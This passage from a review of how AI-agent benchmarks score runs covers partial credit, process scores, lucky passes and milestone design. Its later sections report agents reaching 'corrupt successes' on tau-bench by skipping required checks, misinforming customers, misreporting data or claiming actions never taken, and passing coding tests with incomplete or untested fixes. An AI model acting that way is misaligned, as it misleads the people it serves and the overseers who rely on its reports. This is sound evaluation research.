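Dong and colleagues applied these rules to five benchmarks. The last three columns give the number of tiers among the top ten agents, or among all seven for SWE-fficiency:

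| Benchmark | Agents | Tasks | Runs that beat the reference (%) | Pass or fail | Credit below only | Credit below and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 145 | 40 | 47.8 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (speeding up software) | 7 | 430 | 36.3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| AlgoTune (speeding up algorithms) | 18 | 154 | 70.6 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| METR's tasks (mostly software and research) | 20 | 210 | 3.7 | 3 | 3 | not available |
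| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | 27 | 74 | 10.8 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

On ALE-Bench, five models reach the median human's score on 39 of the 40 problems, so partial credit below that score can't separate them. Extra credit above it separates them into three tiers, even if runs below it still get 0. With only 40 tasks, the exact number of tiers is uncertain, but the graded score gave at least two in 99.6 per cent of resamples, while pass/fail scoring always gave one.

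On SWE-fficiency, by contrast, agents still fail often enough for pass/fail scoring to separate them into four tiers. Giving credit for partial speed improvements adds a fifth tier, but extending credit beyond the expert's speed brings the number back to four.

The benchmark's official score puts all the agents in one tier, even though it is continuous and has no cap. It uses a harmonic mean, which is very sensitive to low values. For example, the ordinary average of 1, 1, 1 and 0.01 is 0.75, but the harmonic mean is 0.04. A few failures can therefore hide differences on all the other tasks.

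In these five benchmarks, credit for unfinished work added a tier only on SWE-fficiency, and it removed one on MLE-bench. This is weak support for the idea that crediting partial progress generally helps distinguish the best agents. The result might differ for weaker agents, which leave more work unfinished.

Dong and colleagues give some evidence of whether agents changed places, which the number of tiers doesn't show. They compare each score with the contest ratings of 95 newer models on ALE-Bench, using Kendall's correlation, which is roughly the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The correlation is 0.91 for pass/fail scoring, 0.86 with credit only below the reference, and 0.94 with credit on both sides of it. So pass/fail scoring already puts the whole field in roughly the same order as the contest ratings, even though it can't rank the top ten.

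Moving the pass mark has a larger effect. If a pass requires matching the contest winner, the correlation drops to 0.61. That pass mark splits the top ten into two tiers, but 73 per cent of the models score zero on every task, so it can't rank them against each other.

The researchers also ran four models on 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and recorded the quantities that its tests normally measure and discard. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on passes. On one task, all their runs passed, but Opus made the program 10.9 times faster while the other two typically made it 1.3 times faster. Across all 13 tasks, scoring by the measured quantities found a significant difference between one more pair of models than pass/fail scoring did, but that difference was no longer significant when only passing runs counted. Large differences on single tasks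 may therefore produce only a weak overall ranking.

### Four rules from strict to loose

Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, introduced KNOWS, a benchmark of 110 tasks in which agents search the web and produce a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Each task has about six checkpoints, and each checkpoint has several steps. They score the same results by four rules:

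- Complete tasks: a task counts only if every step is correct.
- Complete checkpoints: the share of checkpoints in which every step is correct.
- Checkpoint average: the share of correct steps in each checkpoint, averaged over the checkpoints.
- All steps: the share of correct steps in the whole task, so checkpoints with more steps count for more.

One of their tasks is to make slides about the history of video games for a school class. It has four checkpoints, with 6, 8, 4 and 4 steps. Suppose deck A gets 6, 6, 4 and 1 of those steps right, and deck B gets 5, 7, 3 and 3:

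| Rule | Deck A | Deck B |
|---|---|---|
| Complete tasks | 0 | 0 |
| Complete checkpoints | 0.50 | 0 |
| Checkpoint average | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| All steps | 0.77 | 0.82 |

Deck B has more correct steps but no finished part. Deck A has two finished parts and one that is mostly wrong. A rule that gives partial credit for each correct step therefore ranks Deck B higher, while one that gives it for each finished part ranks Deck A higher.

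The results for the seven agents, as percentages, are:

| Agent | Complete tasks | Complete checkpoints | Checkpoint average | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Comet | 2.7 | 35.4 | 70.0 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.5, with screenshots | 0 | 21.8 | 49.5 | 46.7 |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 0 | 21.6 | 45.4 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5.5, text only | 0 | 20.6 | 41.9 | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with screenshots | 0 | 16.7 | 42.5 | 39.1 |
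| DeepSeek V4 Pro, text only | 0 | 12.6 | 31.1 | 26.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, text only | 0 | 6.4 | 17.0 | 13.6 |

The strictest rule barely ranks the agents, because Comet completed three tasks and the other six agents completed none. The number of completed tasks has a rank correlation of 0.61 with each of the other scores, but only because Comet came first on all of them. The correlation would be the same for any order of the other six.

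The three partial scores are more informative to compare. These are the rank correlations calculated from the published scores:

| Tasks | Complete checkpoints and checkpoint average | Complete checkpoints and all steps | Checkpoint average and all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (25) | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Spreadsheets (45) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Slides (40) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| All (110) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

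As on DataClawBench, the rankings disagree most on a small subset of tasks and hardly at all on the whole benchmark. On documents, Atlas ranks second on complete checkpoints and fifth on all steps, while Claude Opus 4.7 with screenshots ranks fourth on complete checkpoints and second on all steps. Atlas leads Claude by only one percentage point on complete checkpoints, or one or two checkpoints over the 25 tasks, while Claude leads by 8.4 points on all steps. Gemini and Kimi are similarly close under one rule and further apart under the other on DataClawBench's hard tasks.

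Which rule is better also depends on what the user needs. One of Comet's slide decks had 59 per cent of its steps correct but only 14 per cent of its checkpoints complete. Gill and colleagues considered the deck unusable, so the stricter partial score is a better measure of its practical value.

### Changing the formula on DMAIC-Bench

Some benchmarks combine several aspects of a run into one score, using a formula the designer chooses. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much that choice matters for 13 agents on 97 industrial data-analysis tasks.

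In these tasks, some analyses are valid only if an earlier check succeeds. For example, a factory can't trust its reject rate if its inspectors disagree about which products to reject. So the correct choice may be to stop early. In one such task, all 13 agents correctly found that the inspectors were unreliable and then analysed the reject rate anyway.

The official score, called the reward, is

reward = H × (1 − U) × I

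H is the harmonic mean of four shares: the share of required analyses that the agent ran, the share of the agent's analyses that were required, the share of its numerical results that were correct, and the share of its decisions about the route that were correct. U is a penalty for misusing statistical methods. I is 0 if the agent used data it wasn't supposed to have, and 1 otherwise.

Peng and colleagues recalculated the ranking with 11 other formulas:

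| Change to the formula | Rank correlation with the official score | Largest move (places) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average of the four shares | 0.98 | 2 |
| Geometric mean | 1.00 | 0 |
| Lowest of the four shares | 0.98 | 2 |
| No misuse penalty | 0.99 | 1 |
| No penalty for using withheld data | 1.00 | 0 |
| Route decisions count double | 0.99 | 1 |
| Misuse penalty doubled, quadrupled or subtracted (three formulas) | 1.00 | 0 |
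| Misuse as a fifth component of the harmonic mean | 0.99 | 1 |
| Route decisions only | 0.90 | 3 |

The first ten alternatives hardly change the ranking, but most of them combine the same information in slightly different ways. The misuse penalty, for example, averages only 0.023, so even quadrupling it has little effect. When the route alone is scored, which discards three of the four components, five agents move at least two places.

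Their repeated runs allow a stricter comparison. Each agent attempted every task three times, and the researchers report how often it followed the whole correct route. The last two columns convert those rates into numbers of tasks:

| Agent | Mean reward | Correct route in all three attempts (of 97) | Correct route at least once (of 97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.662 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.649 | 22 | 34 |
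| Kimi K3 | 0.603 | 18 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.599 | 20 | 34 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.599 | 20 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.592 | 14 | 27 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.582 | 21 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.564 | 17 | 31 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.557 | 23 | 28 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.556 | 19 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.542 | 20 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.404 | 15 | 23 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.379 | 10 | 22 |

The rank correlation between mean reward and correct routes in all three attempts is only 0.53. When agents are ranked by correct routes instead of reward, Claude Fable 5.1 rises from ninth to second and DeepSeek V4 Pro falls from sixth to twelfth. Fable may rise partly because it ran many analyses the task didn't need, which lower its reward but don't necessarily make its route wrong.

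However, the nine agents from second to tenth place on this strict measure are only six tasks apart. The standard error of a count near 20 is about four tasks, even before allowing for the similarity between tasks from the same industrial case, so much of the reordering could be noise. The measures also reward different things. GPT-6 Astra has the most tasks with three correct routes, but both GLM agents have more tasks than it does with at least one correct route.

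Rescoring can't show what agents would have done if they had known about a different rule. Peng and colleagues reran the agents with an instruction explaining that a justified early stop counted as completing the task and that continuing with invalid data earned nothing. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23 to 79 per cent where it should stop or change course, but fell from 82 to 67 per cent where it should continue.

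The reward rankings with and without this instruction correlate at about 0.79. Telling agents how they would be scored changed the ranking more than any of the 11 new formulas did, although new runs also add some random variation.

### Pass rates and average scores

A pass rate and an average score can also differ when runs do well on some measures and poorly on others. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) took software from published papers, deleted each paper's main contribution, and asked agents to write something better. A run passes only if it beats the original code on every measure, such as speed and accuracy, and on every test case. Each run also gets a final score from 0 to 100, which lets a good result on one measure make up for a poor result on another.

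Most runs that beat the original code's final score still failed, and some runs passed with a final score no higher than the original's. On a video-generation task, GPT-6 Astra's program was faster on every clip and produced better images on average, but it failed because image quality was too low on two clips.

A failed run here may be better overall than a successful one, so it differs from an unfinished run that gets partial credit. The final score suits someone who can accept lower quality on a few clips in exchange for speed, while the pass rate suits someone who needs a replacement that is at least as good on every clip.

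The effect on the ranking of agents is less clear. Mang and colleagues plot the 12 agents' mean scores but don't list them. They report that the pass rate and their capability index rank the agents in nearly the same order. The index estimates each agent's strength from its results on individual measures and from how far its final score is above or below the original's. Since a pass is success on every measure, the two rankings share much of the same information and would tend to agree.

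Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work* leaderboard has a clearer reversal. On the 122 tasks of Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol has a higher pass rate than two other agents but a much lower average score:

| Agent | Pass rate (%) | Average score (%) | Estimated score on failed tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 30.3 | 48.4 | 26 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash in Codex | 29.5 | 58.9 | 42 |
| GLM 5.3 in ZCode | 26.2 | 54.4 | 38 |

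The last column uses the formula for failed-run progress and assumes that every passed task scored 100 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol passed just one more task than MiniMax M3.1 Flash, so their pass rates are nearly equal, but their scores on failed tasks differ by about 16 points. GPT-5.6 Sol also produced 3.1 million output tokens, compared with 17.4 million for each of the others. This may be because it stopped sooner on tasks it couldn't solve, as Kimi-K2.5 seemed to do on DataClawBench.

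### When rescoring changes the order

Agents of clearly different ability usually keep their order, even when their scores change a lot. On HarveyAI-Lab, partial credit raises the average score from 0.2 to 29 per cent without any agent overtaking another.

The order is much less stable when the original rule leaves agents tied or nearly tied. A new rule may then separate them because of a real difference or just noise, and the size of the gap under that rule helps show which. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on failed tasks is good evidence of a difference, but neighbouring agents on SWE-bench Verified swap places no more often than they would under random deletions.

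Partial credit helps separate agents only if they also differ in the part of the scale where it gives credit. Credit for unfinished work can separate agents when nearly every run fails, as it does on KNOWS. On ALE-Bench, the best agents nearly always pass, so only credit for better results can separate them.

Rankings can change more when the new rule measures something different, such as whether an agent follows the right route every time instead of whether it produces good analyses on average. A low correlation between the two scores then isn't evidence that either is faulty, but the user has to decide which of those things matters before judging which agent is better.

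## What process scores add once the outcome is known

Even when two rankings match closely, runs that end the same way can differ greatly in how the agents got there. Researchers can find these differences by comparing process scores among runs with the same outcome. These scores can cover milestones, detours, loops and recovery from mistakes.

### A map of an app's screens

*How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduced GraceBench, which tests agents that operate phone apps by tapping, swiping and typing. Eleven models each attempted 169 tasks in ten apps on real Android phones. They attempted each task twice, once with a brief instruction and once with a detailed description of one valid route, for a total of 3,718 runs of up to 15 actions each.

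For each app, the researchers built a graph linking its screens by the actions that lead from one to another. The ten graphs have 2,909 screens and 3,116 links. Each task uses the part of the graph that leads to its goal, including alternative routes. AI evaluators match video of the run to the graph and label each step as on the path, stuck, off the path or returning to it.

The main measures are:

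- completion: the share of the task's required links that the run completed
- deviation rate: the share of steps that left the path
- loop burden: the share of steps spent in loops, calculated only for runs that contain a loop
- recovery ability: 1 divided by the number of steps the agent took to return to the path, or 0 if it never returned, averaged over all its detours.

Suppose a task has four required links. One run follows them in four steps. Another follows the first link, strays for two steps, returns on the fourth step and then follows the other three links. Both runs succeed and reach full completion. The second has a deviation rate of 2/7, or 0.29, and a recovery ability of 1/2, because it returned two steps after it first strayed.

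These two runs would also get the same milestone score. Zhang, Liang and colleagues point out that milestone scores don't reflect what an agent does between milestones. This matters if, for example, a company uses the agent to test an app and records the app's speed and memory use during the run, because a detour distorts the measurements.

Completion can also penalise a successful run. With brief instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 63.9 per cent of its runs, but its average completion was 62.6 per cent. If every successful run had been complete, average completion would have been at least 63.9 per cent, so some successful runs must have skipped links that the benchmark lists as required.

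### Runs with the same result

Of the 1,294 successful runs on GraceBench, 51.2 per cent contain at least one deviation or loop. A run with one wrong tap counts the same as a run with a long detour, so this figure doesn't show that half of all successes are bad. It is also sensitive to labelling errors. An evaluator that wrongly marked 2 per cent of steps as deviations would flag about 15 per cent of clean eight-step runs.

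The researchers then paired runs by different models that had the same task, instructions, result and completion. Among failed pairs in which both runs had strayed, recovery ability differed by at least 0.2 in 860 of 1,444 pairs (59.6 per cent). Among successful pairs, the share was 53.3 per cent. Deviation rates differed by at least 0.2 in 47.8 per cent of failed pairs and 23.0 per cent of successful pairs.

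Runs with equal outcomes clearly differ, but these figures don't show that the models do. A run with one detour can only have a recovery ability of 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so most differences are larger than 0.2. If every model were identical and each run were equally likely to score 1, 1/2 or 0, two thirds of pairs would differ by at least 0.2, a larger share than GraceBench found. Telling whether the models differ would require comparing repeated runs of one model, but each model attempted each task only once per instruction.

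Detours seem to affect the result. Among runs that strayed at a similar stage of the same task, with similar progress, 25.9 per cent of those that returned within three steps succeeded, compared with 12.8 per cent of those that didn't. Some of that gap may exist because some mistakes are easier to undo than others. Even among the 1,301 runs that recovered from every detour, only 408 succeeded.

Comparing detailed and brief instructions gives better evidence that process measures add information beyond the outcome. The number of successful runs was practically the same, at 639 with detailed instructions and 655 with brief ones. But with brief instructions, which left the agents to find their own way, the average deviation rate was 5.2 percentage points higher and completion was 3.0 points lower.

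### Which differences appear again on new tasks

Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested whether the measures reflect differences between the models or just chance. They split the 169 tasks in half, ranked the 11 models on each half and compared the rankings, repeating this with 1,000 different splits. The last two columns of the table give the average rank correlation between halves. The other two columns compare each measure with success, calculated from the published scores for each model. A positive number in these columns means that models with more successes also did better on the process measure.

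| Measure | Agreement with success, detailed | Agreement with success, brief | Agreement between halves, detailed | Agreement between halves, brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 0.97 | 0.94 | not reported | not reported |
| Deviation rate | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Loop burden | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Recovery ability | −0.45 | −0.11 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Completion, the measure most like a progress score, ranks the models almost exactly as success does, and so does the deviation rate. The deviation rate's ranking is very repeatable, but it adds little to a leaderboard that already lists success rates.

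Loop burden is more useful because its ranking is repeatable and differs more from the success ranking. For example, UI-TARS-1.5-7B ranks second to last on success with both kinds of instruction, but has the second-lowest loop burden with brief instructions. It fails mostly by straying from the path, while Qwen3.8-27B fails more by repeating itself.

Recovery ability is harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest success rate and the lowest recovery ability, but successful runs have a higher average recovery ability than failed ones (0.73 against 0.57 with detailed instructions). Both can be true if strong models mainly make mistakes that are hard to undo, while weaker models make more easy ones and get credit for undoing them. Progress on failed runs has the same kind of bias. The bias could recur on new tasks, so a repeatable ranking doesn't rule it out. To compare recovery fairly,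 researchers would have to start every model from the same wrong screen.

### Process and outcome in single runs

If good work usually leads to good results, process scores should be higher in successful runs. Tests of this on three benchmarks gave quite different results.

*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 16 tasks from published biology studies, such as counting cells or tracking bacteria through 800 video frames. The outcome score compares the agent's output files with the study's data. For the process score, a vision-language model checks the agent's code, figures and reports against an expert's list of good practices, from choosing a suitable method to documenting the work.

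Over 282 runs by six agents, process and outcome scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.29, which fell to 0.09 when the researchers left out runs with an outcome close to zero. A cell biologist also scored 20 of the runs without seeing the model's decisions, and those scores had a correlation of −0.03 with the outcome. Five of the 20 runs had an outcome below 0.1, but the biologist gave them process scores between 0.74 and 0.82. With only 20 runs, the 95 per cent interval for the biologist's correlation is about −0.47 to 0.42, so it is compatible with the 0.29 found using the model's scores.

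Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, found a stronger relationship on 320 everyday office and personal tasks. A language model scores every turn of a run on four qualities, each from 0 to 1:

turn score = goal alignment × (0.4 × efficiency + 0.4 × use of information + 0.2 × checking of results)

Goal alignment multiplies the other parts of a turn's score, so an efficient turn spent on the wrong goal scores zero. A run's process score is the average over its turns. It correlated with success at 0.466, and successful runs scored 0.945 standard deviations higher than failed ones. If both sets of scores are roughly normal, a random successful run outscores a random failed one about three times in four. The process score is therefore related to success, but much too loosely to replace checking the answer.

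*RigorBench* (Madiraju and Madiraju, 2026) found a clearer link between process scores and outcomes when comparing scaffolds than when comparing runs within one. It tested Gemini 3.5 Flash in four scaffolds on 100 programming tasks, using a process score that rewards planning, testing, recovering from errors and similar habits. Agent-Rigor, a scaffold that forces the model to plan first, had both the highest process score (0.53, against 0.39 to 0.41 for the others) and the highest outcome score (0.83, against 0.64 to 0.72). Within a single scaffold, process and outcome scores were barely correlated (0.12 for Agent-Rigor and 0.05 for the simplest scaffold).

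The difference between scaffolds depends on a single system, Agent-Rigor. Among the other three, Agent-Skills has the best outcome and the lowest process score. Madiraju and Madiraju, who also developed Agent-Rigor, acknowledge that its high process score is partly built in. Their formula gives planning a weight of 0.15, and Agent-Rigor scored 0.82 on planning against 0.22 for the simplest scaffold. This accounts for 0.09 of the 0.13 gap between the two scaffolds' process scores. Agent-Rigor may well produce better code, but this comparison can't show that better habits in general are the reason.

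### Why averages agree more than single runs

ClawTrack and BIABench show the same contrast. The table compares the correlations for single runs with rank correlations calculated from each agent's published averages.

| Benchmark | Single runs | Averages for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| ClawTrack | 0.47 | 0.93 (20 models) |
| BIABench | 0.29 (six agents) | 0.65 (13 combinations of scaffold and model) |
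| RigorBench | 0.12 and 0.05 (within one scaffold) | 0.40 (4 scaffolds) |

Averaging can produce this gap by itself. Suppose an agent's general ability accounts for 10 per cent of the variance in both its process scores and its outcomes, and the rest is unrelated noise from run to run. Across all runs, the correlation is then 0.10, and within one agent it is zero. If each agent attempts 100 tasks, averaging cuts the noise variance to a hundredth, and the correlation between the agents' averages becomes

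0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90/100) = 0.92

A process score can rank agents almost exactly as accuracy does and still be useless for telling which runs succeeded. A weak correlation between process score and success in single runs therefore doesn't mean that the process score will rank the agents differently.

### What a weak correlation can mean

The most interesting explanation for a weak correlation between process scores and final accuracy is that the process score measures something that final accuracy doesn't. For example, an analyst can document every step and choose a standard method but still get the wrong cell count because of one badly chosen threshold. A reviewer may want to know both whether the work was careful and whether the count was correct.

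Another explanation is that the process score is a poor measure. Random error in either score weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of process score × reliability of outcome score)

Reliability is the share of a score's variance that isn't random error. On BIABench, the biologist's and the judging model's process scores for the 20 runs had a correlation of 0.54. If that is roughly the reliability of the process score and the outcome has no error, a true correlation of 0.39 between process and outcome would appear as 0.29. Random error could therefore explain part of why the observed correlation is weak. This calculation doesn't account for a process score that consistently measures the wrong thing, such as the neatness of reports.

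Too little variation in process scores has a similar effect, because a score that is nearly the same for every run can't separate good results from bad ones. If the correlation were 0.5 over a wide range of work, it would fall to about 0.28 among runs with half the usual spread in process scores. This probably matters on BIABench, where the judging model gave almost no run less than 0.5. In the biologist's review, runs failed only 4 per cent of the critical items, compared with 31 per cent of the major items and 44 per cent of the minor ones, so most of the variation came from the less important items.

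The agents' averages on BIABench have the same ambiguity. Agentic-J has the highest process score of the six agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, at 0.87, but comes fifth on outcome. It might be unusually careful and unlucky with its results, or it might produce the kind of record that the list rewards. (Pan and colleagues helped develop Agentic-J, though they use only outcomes for their ranking.)

The correlation alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart. A better test is whether the process score predicts something that the outcome and other easily obtained information don't.

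### Predicting a hidden result

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed such an experiment in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*. They gave agents 158 real software bugs and asked them to write a test that detects each one, before any fix existed. The agents could see whether their test failed on the faulty code, as it should, but not whether it would pass after the real fix and still fail after an unrelated change. The researchers checked that afterwards with material that neither the agents nor the judging models had seen.

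The visible result was a poor predictor of the hidden one. Of 1,255 runs, 722 produced a test that ran and failed, as it should, but only 208 of those 722 tests met the hidden standard.

Five versions of the open model Qwen3 then judged the work in each run on five qualities without seeing either result. The researchers measured how well different information predicted the hidden result in repositories left out of the fitting. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a random good run gets a higher prediction than a random bad one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the results with the largest judge, which has 32 billion parameters:

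| Information already available | AUC without process score | AUC with process score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible result | 0.668 | 0.820 | 0.152 |
| Visible result and cost | 0.826 | 0.876 | 0.050 |
| Visible result, cost and counts of actions | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.020 |
| Cost, for the 722 tests that ran and failed | 0.644 | 0.746 | 0.103 |

The number of tokens, the number of turns and the time taken together improve the prediction about as much as the process score does, and any benchmark can record them without a judge. Comparing a process score only with the visible result would therefore exaggerate what the score adds.

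The process score from the largest Qwen3 judge still added 0.050 beyond what the visible result and cost provide, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.013 to 0.095. The four smaller judges, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, added between 0.014 and 0.023, and none of those gains was clearly different from zero. Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model from another family, added 0.049. In this test, process scores were useful only when they came from a sufficiently capable model.

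Adding the process score raised the AUC from 0.826 to 0.876, but adding simple counts instead, such as how many files the agent read and how many tests it ran, raised it only to 0.827. These figures don't support Yan and colleagues' conclusion that such counts can recover most of the process score's gain. The gain shrank when the counts were included because the prediction that used both reached only 0.847, worse than the one without the counts. The extra counts may have fitted patterns that didn't hold in other repositories.

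The last row of the table comes closest to comparing tests with equal outcomes, since all 722 had the same visible result. Of the tests with an above-median process score, 42.0 per cent were good, compared with 17.2 per cent of the rest.

The researchers also found 46 pairs of runs in which the same model attempted the same task with the same visible result but opposite hidden results. The run with the good hidden result had the higher process score in 26 pairs and the lower one in 9, and the other 11 were ties. The score was right in 74 per cent of the pairs it could separate, or 68 per cent if each tie counts as half. The sample is small, but because this comparison removes differences in model and task difficulty, it is the most direct evidence that a process score can contain information the visible outcome doesn't.

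How much the process score adds depends on the agent. Its gain over the visible result and cost was 0.110 for runs by the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, but only 0.020 and 0.012 for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. The visible result and cost predicted the hidden result much less well for the smallest model, which left more for the process score to add. The size of the gain may differ for other models and repositories, since all three models are far weaker than current leading ones and 91 per cent of the good tests came from two repositories.

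The process score was more useful for discarding bad runs than for choosing the best one. When half the runs were rejected, adding the score to the prediction kept 97.1 per cent of the good ones instead of 93.3 per cent, or about eight more runs. Adding it improved the choice of the best of several attempts at the same task by only 0.006.

Judges also have to score the process without access to the result. When Yan and colleagues gave the 32-billion-parameter judge the visible result, the AUC of its process score alone rose from 0.728 to 0.831 on the same runs. A process score may therefore correlate well with outcomes just because the judge was given them.

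### Correct answers from poor runs

A lucky pass is a run that reaches a correct outcome by a poor or accidental route. DataClawBench can't detect lucky passes because it measures progress only on wrong answers.

Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, looked for lucky passes in 1,815 runs by eight older models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They label each step as exploring, editing, testing or bookkeeping. For each task, they merge five successful runs into a graph of routes to a solution, leaving out the run they are scoring. The quality score, from 0 to 100, combines how closely a run matches those routes with how orderly it is. An agent that keeps going back and repeating itself scores lower than one that finds the problem, edits the code and tests the result.

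Of the 1,136 passing runs, 122, or 10.7 per cent, scored below 47, which Sahoo and colleagues count as lucky. They sort these into five types:

| Type of lucky pass | Runs |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until something worked | 42 |
| Incomplete fix that the tests accepted | 41 |
| Short fix without testing | 19 |
| Valid but unusual solution | 15 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 |

The valid but unusual solutions aren't really lucky, and without them the share of successes counted as lucky falls to 9.4 per cent. The share also depends on the cutoff and on a ten-point bonus that every passing run receives, so it is better for comparing models than for estimating how much success is luck.

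Some types of failure matter more than others. In one run, GPT-4.1 fixed a one-line bug and confirmed the fix by running the tests at step 43, then kept reading directories for another 57 steps. The only harm was a bill for 2.6 million tokens. An incomplete fix is worse, because the user gets faulty code that looks finished.

The task with the most lucky passes, 16 of the 122, suggests that lucky passes sometimes result from inadequate tests. Two of its passing runs apparently never edited the faulty code. The GPT-5.3-Codex run wrote a script to reproduce the bug and stopped, and the GPT-4.1 run spent 34 steps reading and searching. If those descriptions are right, either the tests accepted unfixed code or the record missed an edit. The low quality score is useful here because it flags a pass that someone should check.

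The quality ranking differs a lot from the ranking by pass rate. The fourth column below covers failed runs too and removes the bonus for passing:

| Model | Pass rate (%) | Quality of passing runs | Quality of all runs, without bonus | Lucky share of passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9 | 66.2 | 56.1 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8 | 67.4 | 57.4 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3 | 56.7 | 45.8 | 18.7 |
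| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6 | 56.1 | 43.0 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9 | 58.3 | 42.5 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9 | 59.2 | 43.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 34.9 | 63.4 | 49.3 | 4.1 |

Pass rate and the quality of passing runs have a rank correlation of only 0.24. GPT-4o has the lowest pass rate but ranks third on quality. Its high rank does not appear to come from passing mostly easy tasks, as weak models tend to do. The quality order of all eight models is the same on the 22 tasks that every model solved at least once, and GPT-4o is still third when its failed runs are included. Over all runs, quality scored without the bonus has a rank correlation of 0.45 with pass rate.

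The quality score measures something other than the pass rate, but that may be style more than skill. GPT-4o works methodically and still fails two thirds of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 17 of the 19 short fixes without testing. The lack of testing should concern a user who relies on the agent to check its work, but may not bother one who has their own good tests.

Wu and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a ClawTrack run that got a perfect task score but a process score of only 0.38. The agent spent turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches before coming across the answer. They count a run as a reliable pass only if its process score is at least 0.60, and report that this rule filters "21.2% of lucky passes". The phrase could mean that 21.2 per cent of passes are lucky, or that the rule catches 21.2 per cent of the lucky ones.

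Their training experiment is better evidence that the quality of a correct run matters. They fine-tuned three Qwen3 models on 5,000 randomly chosen correct runs, and separately on the 5,000 correct runs with the highest process scores. With the high-scoring runs, the average task score was 0.41 instead of 0.33 for the smallest model, 0.57 instead of 0.48 for the next, and 0.64 instead of 0.55 for the largest. Since all the training runs were correct, the outcome can't explain the difference. But the high-scoring runs may have come from stronger models or more useful tasks, and the comparison doesn't control for that.

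### Successes that break the rules

An agent can also reach the right result by doing something it wasn't allowed to do. *Beyond Task Completion* examined this on τ-bench, where agents handle requests from simulated airline and shop customers. A run counts as successful there if the agent makes the right changes, such as cancelling the correct order, even if it skipped a required check or misinformed the customer.

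The study's stricter rule also requires the agent to respect the customer's stated wishes, answer their questions, follow company policy, describe that policy correctly, report data accurately and claim only actions it took. In 27 to 78 per cent of successes, depending on the model and the kind of customer, the agent broke at least one of these requirements. The study calls these cases "corrupt successes".

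Each of the three models attempted every task four times. By the ordinary rule, they succeeded in all four attempts on 18 to 58 per cent of tasks. By the stricter rule, the range was 2 to 24 per cent, and the study reports that model rankings reversed. The ordinary ranking already differed between shop and airline tasks. GPT-5 had the highest success rate on both, but Mistral-Large-3 ranked above Kimi-K2-Thinking on shop tasks and below it on airline tasks.

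These percentages are probably more reliable as a warning than as measurements. A run must satisfy all six requirements, so small errors by the judge add up. If the judge wrongly reported a violation in 5 per cent of cases for each requirement, independently, it would reject 26 per cent of perfectly good runs:

1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.26

That is close to the lowest rate in the study. It can't explain the highest rates, but it could affect the ranking if the judge makes more mistakes with some models than with others. The judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three models tested.

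The study's manual analysis of 131 corrupt successes also found different problems in each model. Kimi-K2-Thinking's violations were mostly about policy, while Mistral-Large-3 more often misreported policies or data. GPT-5's violations were spread more widely. The analysis also found faults in the benchmark. Some tasks leave out legitimate ways to help the customer, and the simulated customer sometimes makes mistakes that let an agent succeed by accident.

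## How reliable milestone scores are

Sampling error can make two agents rank differently on accuracy and progress, and so can the scoring. Someone has to choose the milestones, decide how much each one counts and allow for runs that take another route. A person, a program or a language model then marks which milestones each run reached. A different choice at any of these steps can change the progress ranking even if the runs stay the same.

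### Splitting one milestone into three

Suppose a task has four milestones in a fixed order: a company's revenue, its industry's revenue, the company's market share and a final recommendation. Agents Elm and Fir attempt the task many times and never get the recommendation right. Elm finds the company's revenue in every run but gets no further. Fir reaches no milestones in half its runs and the first three in the other half.

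Another designer finds the first milestone too coarse and replaces it with three: the right table, the company's row and the revenue figure. The task now has six milestones.

| Agent | Progress with four milestones | Progress with six milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Elm | 1/4 = 0.25 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Fir | (0 + 3/4) / 2 = 0.38 | (0 + 5/6) / 2 = 0.42 |

Fir ranks first on the original list and Elm on the new one. Neither list is wrong, but the longer one gives more credit for a good start.

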